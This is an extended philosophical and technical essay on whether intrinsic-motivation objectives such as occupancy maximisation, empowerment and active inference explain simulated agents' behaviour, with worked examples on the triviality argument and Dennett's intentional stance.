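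The choice of state variables can matter as much. In one experiment, an agent shares a small arena with a simulated pet that wanders at random, and the agent can open or close a fence that blocks only the pet. The pet's location is one of the agent's state variables. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 but nearly all the time with β = 1, because a roaming pet makes the next state less certain. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. Freeing the pet would have earned the agent nothing if the programmer had left the pet out of the state variables.

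Changing β can change which half of the track an occupancy-maximising cart prefers. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the right half unreliable, so that a push there sometimes failed and the cart moved as if it had not been pushed. With β = 0, the cart spent less time on the right as failures became more common. As β increased, it spent more time there, even where this could shorten its life considerably.

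### Bodies and boundaries

The philosopher Alex Kiefer makes a related argument in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. He treats empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy as different ways of maximising some entropy subject to a constraint. In active inference the constraint is explicit, because q specifies which states an agent must keep to. In maximum occupancy he finds it implicit in the treatment of death.

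Kiefer thinks the idea that death offers no more entropy is plausible only in toy models. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its parts disperse, which increases the entropy of the whole system. He concludes that death "ought to be *attractive*" to an occupancy agent unless the agent starts with a distinction between itself and its environment. In the simulations, the programmer supplies that distinction by sorting the variables into actions and states.

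To test this with the fork, suppose a dead agent has only one action, but its remains move at random among four equally likely arrangements at every step. With β = 1, being dead has a value of ln 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 13.86, which is twice that of the safe room. With β = 0, its value is zero, because the agent's actions don't cause the disorder. So Kiefer's conclusion that death should attract agents holds for those that value uncertainty in their states. It doesn't apply to the main cart-pole run, which used β = 0, but only because the program had already separated what the agent does from what merely happens. Kiefer seems to be right about the dependence on that separation.

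Defenders of generic objectives can reply that every agent has a body and an environment, and that any theory of behaviour must include them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues take the constraints of embodied agents as one of their principles. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) requires a measure of intrinsic motivation to work in essentially the same way in any body, and to produce behaviour that reflects that body's shape, sensors and available actions. On this view, a bird and a fish can share an objective and still behave differently, and their wings and fins do not specify a task.

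*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that nature defines no reward function for living things, so evolution must have given them intrinsic preferences of some kind. It treats the environment as something to design, and considers adding constraints such as limited energy to help agents organise themselves. It also requires agents to compute intrinsic rewards only from what they observe during their lifetimes. The value of being dead is hard to reconcile with that rule, since a dead agent observes nothing.

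The reply works well for animals. A starved mouse can no longer run, whatever the modeller assumes, so a model that gives it no further actions describes mice accurately. Similarly, a real cart cannot run past the ends of its track. But when the pole passes 36 degrees, the cart's motor still works and all five forces are still available. The rule that cuts five actions to one comes from the balancing problem, where a large angle counts as failure because the engineer wants the pole up. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues widened the angle limit but did not remove it, so their set-up still includes a good part of the engineer's task.

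### The price of dying

Kiefer also objects to the way Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the theories. Their agents could see everything, so one part of active inference, the drive to reduce uncertainty about hidden facts, had no effect. He adds that a fuller version of active inference also favours varied policies, a preference that the formula for expected free energy alone does not include.

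*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) reports a comparison that partly meets both points. Moreno-Bote also helped develop the occupancy principle. The agents live on a grid of five by five cells with food in two opposite corners. Either source may be empty, and an agent can check a source only by standing on it. Elsewhere, the agent relies on a belief, a probability that each source is full, which it updates by Bayes's rule. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores up to 15, and an agent that runs out dies.

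The active-inference agent has a setting, d, that controls how strictly it chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. At d = 0.5 it explored widely and lived for 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it lived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8 per cent of its time at a single food source. A fairer comparison with the occupancy agent is at d = 0.8, where the two lived about equally long. The occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the two food sources per thousand steps and spent 26 per cent of its time standing on food, while the active-inference agent made 3.8 trips and spent 41 per cent. No value of d that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried matched the occupancy agent's distribution over the grid.

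That is good evidence that the two objectives differ even when hidden facts matter and both agents act with some randomness. The difference does not show that either agent operates without a survival constraint. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept much of Kiefer's diagnosis. They write that survival in their occupancy agent emerges implicitly "through the treatment of terminal states", and their program assigns the value zero to every state without energy.

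The active-inference agent also needs a penalty for death, and its behaviour changes with the size of that penalty. The model gives death a preference of one in a million, which makes the penalty for each step spent dead −ln(10⁻⁶), or 13.8. At a discount of 0.99, the total penalty for staying dead for ever is about 1,382. With that penalty, the agent lived long but kept to a small part of the grid. With no penalty and d below about 2.5, it ranked a nearly starved state above a well-fed one and so was, in the paper's words, "rewarded for starving". This matches the case of the agent at the fork, but in a published simulation and under a different objective.

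For the main comparison they set the penalty at 100, which corresponds to a preference for death of 0.37 instead of one in a million. They chose this value because the agent then both survived and explored. The occupancy agent's zero is better justified, because the formula gives zero for any state with only one action. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that their principle has no parameter to tune, and they did not adjust this value to improve the behaviour. But the zero still depends on the decision to give a dead agent exactly one action.

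## Whether "any behaviour maximises something" applies here

An occupancy agent can't act until someone has specified what it maximises, including the value of being dead. A sceptic can instead start from a record of what the agent did and write an objective that this behaviour trivially maximises. If that always works, saying that the cart "maximises its options" might be no more informative than saying that it did what it did.

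### The argument and the twitching robot

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs this argument in order to answer it. Grace attributes it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who built on an observation that others had made before him. With every step written out, it runs as follows:

1. For any behaviour, we can define a function that is worth 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for anything else.
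2. The behaviour maximises this function, because nothing scores higher than 1.
3. So every behaviour maximises some function, and if all we know about a system is that it maximises some function, we know nothing about what it does.
4. Some behaviour is not directed at any goal.
5. So a system can maximise a function without having a goal.

The function can use numbers other than one and zero. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, it only has to rate the actual history above every other. A function that gives every history the same number also works, since every behaviour then maximises it.

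The function has to score the history as a whole. Suppose a cart's policy lets the pole fall after ten steps, which ends the run, and the function gives one point for each push that matches the policy. Following the policy scores 10 points. A cart that deviated once to save the pole, and then followed the policy for another 30 steps, would score more. The construction works if a single push that doesn't match the policy reduces the score for the entire run to zero.

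Shah's example of behaviour without a goal is a robot that just twitches. A random number generator could drive its motors. The robot maximises the function that assigns 1 to its exact series of twitches, and if it breaks down, that function assigns 1 to the breakdown too. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible might look the same in a short film, but it would have a reason to protect its power supply.

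The twitching robot example comes from a dispute about advanced AI. Suppose a woman will pay a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. She ends up with a cherry again, three pence poorer. Coherence arguments start from cases like this and conclude that an agent does best to give things consistent values and maximise the expected total. Some people inferred from this that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. Shah replied that the twitching robot already satisfies the conclusion of the coherence arguments.

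### Two replies

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising something but denies that step 3 follows. Consistency means only that no behaviour has a probability of zero. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten can produce any sequence of heads and tails, but knowing about the bias still makes the tosses much easier to predict. Similarly, pressure towards coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more common without ruling any out.

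Grace also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can describe as coherent from an agent that is coherent given its actual preferences. In one example, a software assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 for evenings alone and can't attend the classes. An observer could say the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it actually prefers more money and a better membership, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

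In another example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple is likely to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. The carts cannot revise their objectives, so the pressure doesn't act on them, but the distinction between outside and inside does apply. The program in a survival cart adds a point for each step the cart survives, and anyone can read the code that does this. Many other functions fit the recorded pushes equally well, but the program does not compute them.

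Others have replied that describing behaviour as maximising something has to help predict it. To predict the twitching robot, "it will twitch again" is enough. Modelling the whole world, comparing every possible twitch and picking the one that leads to the robot's actual history would take far more work and predict no better. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* makes a similar point about a pocket calculator. One could call it an agent that chooses to display "4" when it receives "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. On this view, the 0/1 function fits the robot's behaviour but gives us no reason to credit the robot with a goal.

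### What the cart would have done

A film of a single run doesn't show how the system would have behaved in other circumstances. Imagine one cart that senses the pole's tilt and corrects it, and another that replays a recording of the first cart's pushes. If the pole starts in exactly the same position, the two runs are identical. If the pole is nudged, the first cart keeps it up and the second lets it fall. The goal of keeping the pole up therefore fits only the first cart, even though it fits both films.

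Shah has conceded that saying a system maximises expected utility is not vacuous once we know its counterfactual behaviour (what it would have done in circumstances that did not arise). That sounds right for the two carts, but a theorem by McGregor, timorl and Virgo shows that it holds only under a further condition.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of sensor readings. The theorist attributes to the system a goal, which is to succeed at something at least once, and beliefs about its environment. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed in the environment the system supposedly believes in, which need not resemble its real one.

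The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every deterministic policy, meaning one that never leaves its action to chance, is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment. The proof constructs such an environment for any given policy. At each step, the system receives a random sensor reading and has a three-in-four chance of success, as long as it keeps doing exactly what the given policy would do. After one wrong action, it enters what the paper calls the "doom" environment, where success never occurs.

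A system that follows the given policy gets an unlimited number of chances and succeeds with probability 1. One that deviates at the first step gets only one chance and fails a quarter of the time. One that always deviates at the third step gets three chances and fails once in 64 runs. Deviating later lowers the chance of success by less, but always lowers it. The chance of success at each step has to be below 1, because if success were certain at the first step, nothing the system did afterwards would matter and many policies would be equally good.

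So even the cart that plays back its recording is uniquely optimal for a goal, if we attribute to it the belief that any other push would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to pick out agents by their behaviour. They doubt that such attributions would often be useful for explaining real agents, and say that their framework doesn't yet include a way to rank attributions.

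The theorem doesn't contradict the point about the two carts, because we assumed there that the playback cart faced an ordinary pole. Counterfactual behaviour rules out attributions only if something else limits the beliefs we can attribute. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's reward from its behaviour, usually sets that limit by assuming that the environment is known.

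The simulated carts allow a similar check. The empowerment agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the cart, which anyone can read in the program. The model contains no rule that one wrong push makes recovery impossible, so attributing that belief to the agent misdescribes the program.

Fixing the beliefs isn't enough. Even if we knew the cart's real environment in full, we could still write a function that equals 1 if every push matches the cart's policy and 0 otherwise, so we also need to limit which functions are allowed.

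### One function for each behaviour, or one function beforehand

The triviality argument rests on the claim that for every behaviour, there is a function that it maximises. This is true, but it allows a new function for each behaviour. It doesn't imply that a function we fixed beforehand leads to a particular behaviour, just as everybody having a mother doesn't imply that somebody is everybody's mother. The claim about a fixed function is much stronger, and it is often false.

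The claim about causal path entropy is of the stronger kind. Wissner-Gross and Freer did not build their formula from the cart's pushes, so it might not produce the swing-up, and Kappen argues that it doesn't. The 0/1 function fits the cart's behaviour by construction, so nobody could raise a similar objection to it. "The cart maximises causal path entropy" is therefore not a trivial redescription, whether or not Kappen is right.

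The objectives that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared pass the same test. If the cart with the survival objective had danced like the one with the occupancy objective, its designers would have had to look for a mistake in the program or in their reasoning.

### Eight policies

A machine with three states and two actions is small enough to check every policy. Its transitions are:

| Present state | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
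|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | A | C |
| C | A | A |

A deterministic policy picks one of two actions in each of the three states, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. We can write each as three digits, giving its actions in A, B and C. Policy 000 moves back and forth between A and B. Policy 010 cycles through A, B and C in that order.

The 0/1 construction fits all eight policies. For policy 010, the function gives 1 to a run in which the machine takes action 0 whenever it is in A or C and action 1 whenever it is in B, and 0 to any other run. To single out one policy, we have to start a run in each state, because a machine that starts in A under policy 000 never reaches C, so its run looks the same as one under 001.

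McGregor and colleagues solve this problem with the random sensor readings in their construction. Here, the theorist would attribute to the machine the belief that A, B and C are equally likely to come next whatever it does. The transition table shows that this belief is false, because action 0 in A always leads to B.

A fixed rule that counts options could require the machine always to move to the state from which the largest number of states can be reached in one further move. The machine can reach two states from A, two from B and one from C. It must therefore go from A to B and from B to A. In C both actions lead to A, so the rule allows either. The rule permits policies 000 and 001 and forbids the other six.

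A machine that picked its policy at random would obey the rule one time in four, so obedience here is only weak evidence that the machine counts options. In a larger machine with ten states where the rule forbids one of two actions, a random policy would obey it in all ten about one time in a thousand.

The claim that behaviour maximises some function can have some content even if we fix only what the function may depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a setting in which only the state at a final time has value. Suppose we apply this setting to the three-state machine, with the same policy and the same values whether one move remains or two.

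With one move left, policy 010 goes from A to B when it could go to C, so B must be worth at least as much as C. It also goes from B to C when it could go to A, so C must be worth at least as much as A. With two moves left, it goes from B through C to A when it could go through A and finish in B, so A must be worth at least as much as B. All three states must therefore have the same value, so every policy is equally good.

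Policy 011 fails in the same way, because it differs only in C, where both actions lead to A. The other six policies each fit some set of unequal values. So "It maximises some function of where it ends up" rules out two of the eight policies, while the option-counting rule rules out six and the 0/1 construction rules out none.

### How triviality can return

The option-counting rule forbids six policies only as long as we leave its settings alone. Suppose we count the states that the machine could be in after exactly two, three or four further moves instead of one:

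| Further moves counted | Options from A | Options from B | Options from C | Policies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 8 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 of 8 |

With four moves, the machine can get anywhere from any starting point, so every policy counts as maximising its options. Someone who saw the machine follow policy 110 and then chose a horizon of four could claim that option counting explained the behaviour, but it would have fit any other policy equally well.

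The choice of variables can have the same effect. If we record the machine's last action along with its state, the two actions in C lead to different results, "A after action 0" and "A after action 1". Every state then has two options, and with a horizon of one move the rule again allows all eight policies. The empowerment cart's imagined outcomes included noise to prevent nearly the same problem.

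Weights can fit a policy more closely. Suppose each state has a weight, and an option counts for the weight of the state it leads to instead of always counting for 1. The value of moving to a state is the total weight of the states that can follow it in one move. The weights below make the machine choose as shown:

| Choice in A | Choice in B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
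| go to B | go to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| go to B | go to C | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| go to C | go to A | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| go to C | go to C | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For example, the second row gives A, B and C values of 2, 4 and 3. The machine therefore chooses B over C when it is in A, and C over A when it is in B. Since its choice in C makes no difference, these four sets of weights cover all eight policies. We could still call the result "option counting", but it would fit any behaviour we observed.

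Published experiments with generic objectives involve choices of this kind on a much smaller scale, such as the length of the empowerment agent's actions or the active-inference agent's penalty for death. Adjusting a single number can't reproduce an arbitrary history of thousands of steps, so neither objective becomes a trivial redescription of the agent's behaviour.

However, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose the penalty to make the agent survive and explore on that grid, so they can't count its survival and exploration there as a successful prediction. They could count what it did on a different grid with the same penalty.

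Before running the cart, its designers could guard against the problem by fixing the horizon, variables and weights, and then predicting what the cart will do with a longer pole or a shorter track. The 0/1 function can't be used to make such a prediction.

### Policies that leave things to chance

The second half of McGregor and colleagues' theorem is that only deterministic policies are uniquely optimal. A policy that tosses a coin between two actions is a mixture of policies that don't, and its probability of success is the average of theirs. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so at least one policy in the mixture does at least as well.

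Occupancy agents give every available action some probability. If the theorem applies to them, an occupancy agent's policy is not the only optimal one for any goal and environment in this framework. McGregor and colleagues do not discuss occupancy agents, so this is an inference from their result. The inference can go further for goals with a deadline, where an agent that might take any action at any step can be optimal only if all actions are always equally good, in which case the goal gives no guidance.

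The usual triviality argument considers functions of histories. The occupancy objective with β = 0 is outside this class because its reward depends on the probabilities in the policy as well as on what happens. Suppose one cart chooses each of ten pushes by tossing a fair coin, and another follows a written list that happens to contain the same ten pushes. Their histories are identical, so any function of histories gives them the same score. If we ignore discounting, the occupancy objective gives the first cart 10 ln 2, or 6.93, and the second cart zero.

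That gives occupancy agents only limited protection from the argument. A sceptic can define a function of policies that equals 1 for the agent's exact policy, including all its probabilities, and 0 for any other. This version of the 0/1 construction fits random policies as easily as the original fits deterministic ones.

The carts may not be random at all, because a computer normally gets its random numbers from a fixed calculation that starts from a number called a seed. If we include the seed and the calculation in the policy, the occupancy cart's pushes are fully determined. The cart is then uniquely optimal for some goal we could attribute to it, like any other deterministic system. The inference therefore holds only if we leave the random number generator out of the description.

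A further limit is that whether a policy is optimal depends on which policies we compare it with. McGregor and colleagues use a puzzle about an absent-minded driver to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies with limited memory. In a simple version, the driver must leave a motorway at the second exit, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. He leaves at the first exit if he always turns off, and misses both if he never does. Tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one in four chance of success, which is better than any other policy without memory.

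The main occupancy agents also choose based on their present state alone. The theorem doesn't rule out an attributed environment in which such an agent's exact probabilities are the best possible among agents that choose this way.

### The ball and the chain

Physics has many functions that let us correctly predict what a system does, even if we fix the function beforehand and don't adjust its settings. Some of the systems that maximise or minimise these functions are ones that nobody thinks have goals.

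A ball thrown straight up and caught one second later follows a path that minimises a quantity called the action, which is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each moment, added up over the flight. Physicists call the general rule the principle of least action, although in some systems the action is only stationary, meaning that small changes to the path hardly alter it.

If we ignore air resistance, the ball rises 1.23 metres and its action is about −4.0 joule-seconds per kilogram. The action would have been zero if the ball had stayed in the hand for that second, or if it had been twice as high at every moment. Every other path between the same two events has a higher action than the real one.

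Like causal path entropy, the action concerns whole paths over a stretch of time. But Newton's laws give the same path for the ball as minimising the action does, using only the force on the ball at each moment and with no comparison between possible paths. A system can therefore be correctly described as minimising something over the future even if it does not look ahead.

A hanging chain, like the hanging pole, comes to rest where its potential energy is least. Suppose a uniform chain two metres long hangs from two nails one metre apart at the same height. It settles into a curve called a catenary, which puts its centre of mass as low as possible, 45.6 centimetres below the nails. If it hung in a V, its centre of mass would be only 43.3 centimetres below them.

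The function here is the total of each link's weight times its height. It predicts the chain's shape before anyone hangs the chain up, so it doesn't come from a record of this particular chain, and the prediction would be wrong if the chain settled into a V. If somebody moves one of the nails, the same function predicts the new shape the chain settles into. If somebody lifts the middle and lets go, the chain returns to where it was. So "the chain minimises its potential energy" is as far from a trivial redescription as anything we can say about the carts.

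Yet nobody thinks the chain is trying to hang low. If a cart has a goal and the chain does not, they must differ in something other than whether they maximise or minimise a function, such as how their behaviour comes about or what we gain by predicting it in terms of beliefs and desires.

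## The intentional stance: goals as patterns that predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would compare the cart and the chain by asking what an observer gains from treating them as agents when predicting their behaviour. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what acts on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when she predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot stove. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended, and ignores the materials. Anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it may no longer work as intended, and the observer has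 to return to the physical stance.

An observer takes the intentional stance, which gave Dennett's 1987 book its title, by treating a system as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predicts that it will do what would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. By default, she assumes it believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light.

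Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires, in the fullest sense, is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance can predict reliably and in many cases.

### The lectern, the chain and the thermostat

That sounds far too generous, and Dennett raises the objection himself. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that we learn nothing from this, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The function that gives 1 to a single history and 0 to all others has the same fault.

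The chain is a harder case, because "it hangs as low as it can" does predict its shape. But the prediction doesn't depend on the chain having beliefs, since no false belief we could attribute to it would help us predict where it hangs.

Attributing a mistaken belief to a cart can help us predict how it will fail. Suppose the controller ignores the cart's position on the track, and its sensor reads zero when the pole leans five degrees to the right. If we say that the cart believes the leaning pole is upright, we can predict that it will hold the pole at five degrees, which it can do only by accelerating steadily to the right at about 0.86 metres per second squared. From rest, it will cover two metres in a little over two seconds and soon run out of track. An engineer could predict the same thing by saying that the sensor is five degrees out, so the talk of belief is useful but not necessary.

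Dennett does not draw a sharp line through such cases. An electrician once told him that lightning looks for the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best, which was sound advice for protecting a water pump. The intentional stance works a little on lightning, better on clams and much better on chess computers. He thinks any attempt to separate things that really have beliefs from things we merely find it useful to treat as if they did would either never end or end arbitrarily.

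Dennett puts the thermostat near the bottom of the scale. We might say it believes that the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but it has no concept of a room or of heat. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states concern this room only because somebody wired it to this room's boiler. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy its own fuel, it could do fewer and fewer other jobs unchanged, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs were about heat. He finds no single point in this progression at which real representation begins.

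The carts are much like the thermostat, because each one responds to only four numbers, the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, and those numbers could describe any other device that obeys the same equations.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

A cleverer observer might not need the intentional stance. An engineer can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians might be as far above us as the engineer is above the thermostat. They could calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street and predict days ahead what ink marks would record the closing share prices. If the stance counts only because we can't manage without it, then people would seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited abilities.

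Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But they would not see that he, or countless other people, could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would predict behaviour is an objective matter.

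He then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human hears Mrs Gardner answer her telephone and gathers from her half of the conversation that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every junction and near-collision along the route. The human's success would baffle the Martian, because the human knew almost nothing about the physical events on which it depended.

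The cart shows the same sort of pattern. If people nudge the pole in a thousand different ways, a Martian can calculate a thousand different series of pushes. The pole ends upright after every series, whatever the details. But the hanging chain shows such a pattern too, so a pattern can be objective without being a goal.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern of any kind as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of ten rows with ninety dots each. Every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A complete list of the dots takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. The instruction "ten black, ten white, repeat" is much shorter, so the pattern is real.

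A rule can still describe a picture when some dots don't fit the rule, but correcting those dots takes extra bits. If one dot in a hundred has the wrong colour, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the corrections. If one in four is wrong, as in one of his pictures, it needs about 730 bits, and the rule plus corrections is still slightly shorter than a list of every dot. If half are wrong, the corrections alone take 900 bits, as many as the list, so no pattern is left. An observer who doesn't need a perfect copy can leave out the corrections and say "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong".

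Calling the picture "A" and sending that single letter would not compress it. Dennett explains in a note that the system of names must cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so the names themselves run to 900 bits. A description tailored to one case saves nothing once we count the information needed to define it.

Dennett uses this test to defend what he calls mild realism, a position between plain realism about beliefs and the view that they are fictions. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking a body apart, but physicists use it to predict a great deal. Dennett also defines the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thinks beliefs, like centres of gravity, are real because they help us describe and predict what people do, and that they need not correspond to separate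 items in the head.

Other philosophers hold views on either side of Dennett's. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better. For Richard Rorty, as Dennett presents him, the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. Dennett replies that astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. In contrast, we rely every day on predictions based on other people's beliefs and desires, and those predictions are usually right.

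Critics doubt that the middle position is stable. According to *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, the view Dennett sketched in his 1987 book is that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though in practice we can't do without talking about them. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test, on which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. "The pole is up" would do well on this test, because the program only needs to compare one angle with a limit.

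### Three ways to predict the pole

For the cart, an observer can choose between physics and at least two attributions of desire:

| Description | What it predicts | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stance | every position of the cart and pole, including the slight sway at the top | the exact starting state, the program, any random numbers it draws, and a calculation for every step |
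| "It wants the pole upright" | the pole will rise from hanging and recover from a nudge | almost nothing |
| "It wants its options open" | the same, if upright is where the options are, and also what the cart will do when the set-up changes | a way to count options, and a calculation of where there are most |

Suppose a visitor gently pushes the pole. An observer who attributes the desire for an upright pole can immediately predict that it will be upright again ten seconds later. An observer who relies on physics has to measure the push first, and he needs a precise measurement if he leaves out the cart's response, because errors in the tilt grow so fast. But the first observer can't use the desire alone to predict where on the track the cart will be, how many swings it will need to raise the pole or how much the pole will sway.

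Attributing a desire to keep options open can fill some of these gaps. If the hinge rusts solid while the pole is hanging, attributing a desire for an upright pole no longer helps us predict where the cart will go. The desire for options still suggests that a cart near one end of its track will move towards the middle, where it can reach more positions in a given time.

But the phrase is too vague to use on its own, because it fits both action entropy, which keeps the pole swinging, and empowerment, which holds it steady. The observer has to specify the measure, the horizon and the available actions, and then work out which position scores highest, which means reproducing much of the program.

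### Short equations and long calculations

The intentional stance has a clearer advantage with a person or a dog, whose behaviour is hopeless to predict from physics in practice, than with a simulated cart and pole. Anyone can read the simulation's equations, which take up a few lines and include everything that affects the motion. It isn't obvious that talking about goals makes prediction any easier there.

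Dennett answers with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it was, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly from this rule. Yet some arrangements of cells act as computers, and such a computer could play chess. One estimate puts the size of a computer like this that also copies itself at about ten trillion cells. An observer who knows that it is playing chess can often guess the next move in her head, while one who applies the rule must follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

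Predicting the cart's motion means tracking four numbers instead of ten trillion cells. At fifty steps a second, ten seconds of motion take 500 small updates. If the controller multiplies each of the four numbers by a constant and adds the results, there is little else to calculate, so the intentional stance saves very little computation.

Predicting the cart's behaviour by working through its program takes more computation when the objective is generic. Before each push, the empowerment agent scores five possible next states. If it runs all 125 action sequences separately from each of them, for 30 time steps, that makes 18,750 imagined steps for one push and over nine million for ten seconds. An observer who simply predicts that the pole will stay up can skip all of this. The upright-pole description therefore saves more work on the empowerment agent's cart, even though its program contains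 no reference to an upright pole, than on the engineer's.

The saving shrinks if the observer may use other shortcuts. "It pushes towards the side on which the pole leans" is as short as "it wants the pole upright", mentions no desires, and also predicts the direction of most pushes during balancing. It doesn't cover the swing-up, which needs another rule about pushing in time with the swing. The goal covers both phases in one phrase, but this advantage is small compared with the one in chess. Some researchers have tried to measure such advantages numerically.

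In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition: we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal that digs, swims, climbs and keeps still to get food, in response to many sights, smells and sounds, meets this condition. We may say that a thermostat tries to keep a room near 68 degrees, but it fails the condition because "the switch closes at 66 and opens at 70" covers everything it does. Bennett calls a goal-based account of such a case false, though perhaps stimulating.

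Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them. Bennett answers that if one kind of movement always follows one kind of stimulus, intuition gives little support to the idea that thoughts guide the movement. If people found that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained how a chameleon catches flies, he expects they would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" If the movement instead follows a wide variety of clues, the animal meets Bennett's condition even with only one way of catching flies.

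The cart does badly on this test whatever its objective. Its inputs are always the same four numbers, and its output is always a push along the track. Raising the pole and balancing it look like different activities, but a single rule turns the numbers into the push in both. For a generic objective, this rule takes millions of steps to apply, but that probably doesn't change the result. Bennett says a single mechanism only has to exist, whether or not anyone has discovered it, and it would be odd if the length of the calculation mattered when ignorance of it did not.

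Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, urges Dennett to adopt the condition, because he thinks Dennett often relies on it without stating it. He would also drop the word "stance", because it suggests that anyone may attribute beliefs to anything. The condition can be met to different degrees, so he and Dennett could agree that the cart is a poor example of a goal-directed system, but they disagree about whether a poor example has a goal at all.

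### When two attributions disagree

Two observers may both predict well and still contradict each other. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour far better than chance, and each treats his errors as noise. But their predictions sometimes differ, and they may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If neither account predicts better in the long run, a realist will ask which of them describes what Ella really wants.

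Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which of two rival accounts is right. Donald Davidson had compared such accounts to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, because rival accounts can lead observers to make different bets, while different temperature scales never do. He maintains that both patterns can be real, much as two different rules might each shorten the description of one noisy picture. Bennett agrees that where no evidence could decide between two beliefs, neither is the right one. The formal framework of McGregor and colleagues usually permits many attributions for one system. They count this as a strength because it reflects the choices an observer has in applying the stance.

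That concession is a large one if we are trying to find out what a person wants. It matters less for the cart, because an experimenter can often change the physics so that predictions from one of the rival interpretations keep failing.

An observer can also read the program to see which objective produces the balance, but she then takes the design stance. Dennett doesn't object to this. He says that predictions from the design stance are more accurate than those from the intentional stance, and that predictions from physics are more accurate still, but that the extra accuracy requires more calculation.

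### Must a goal be a cause inside the system?

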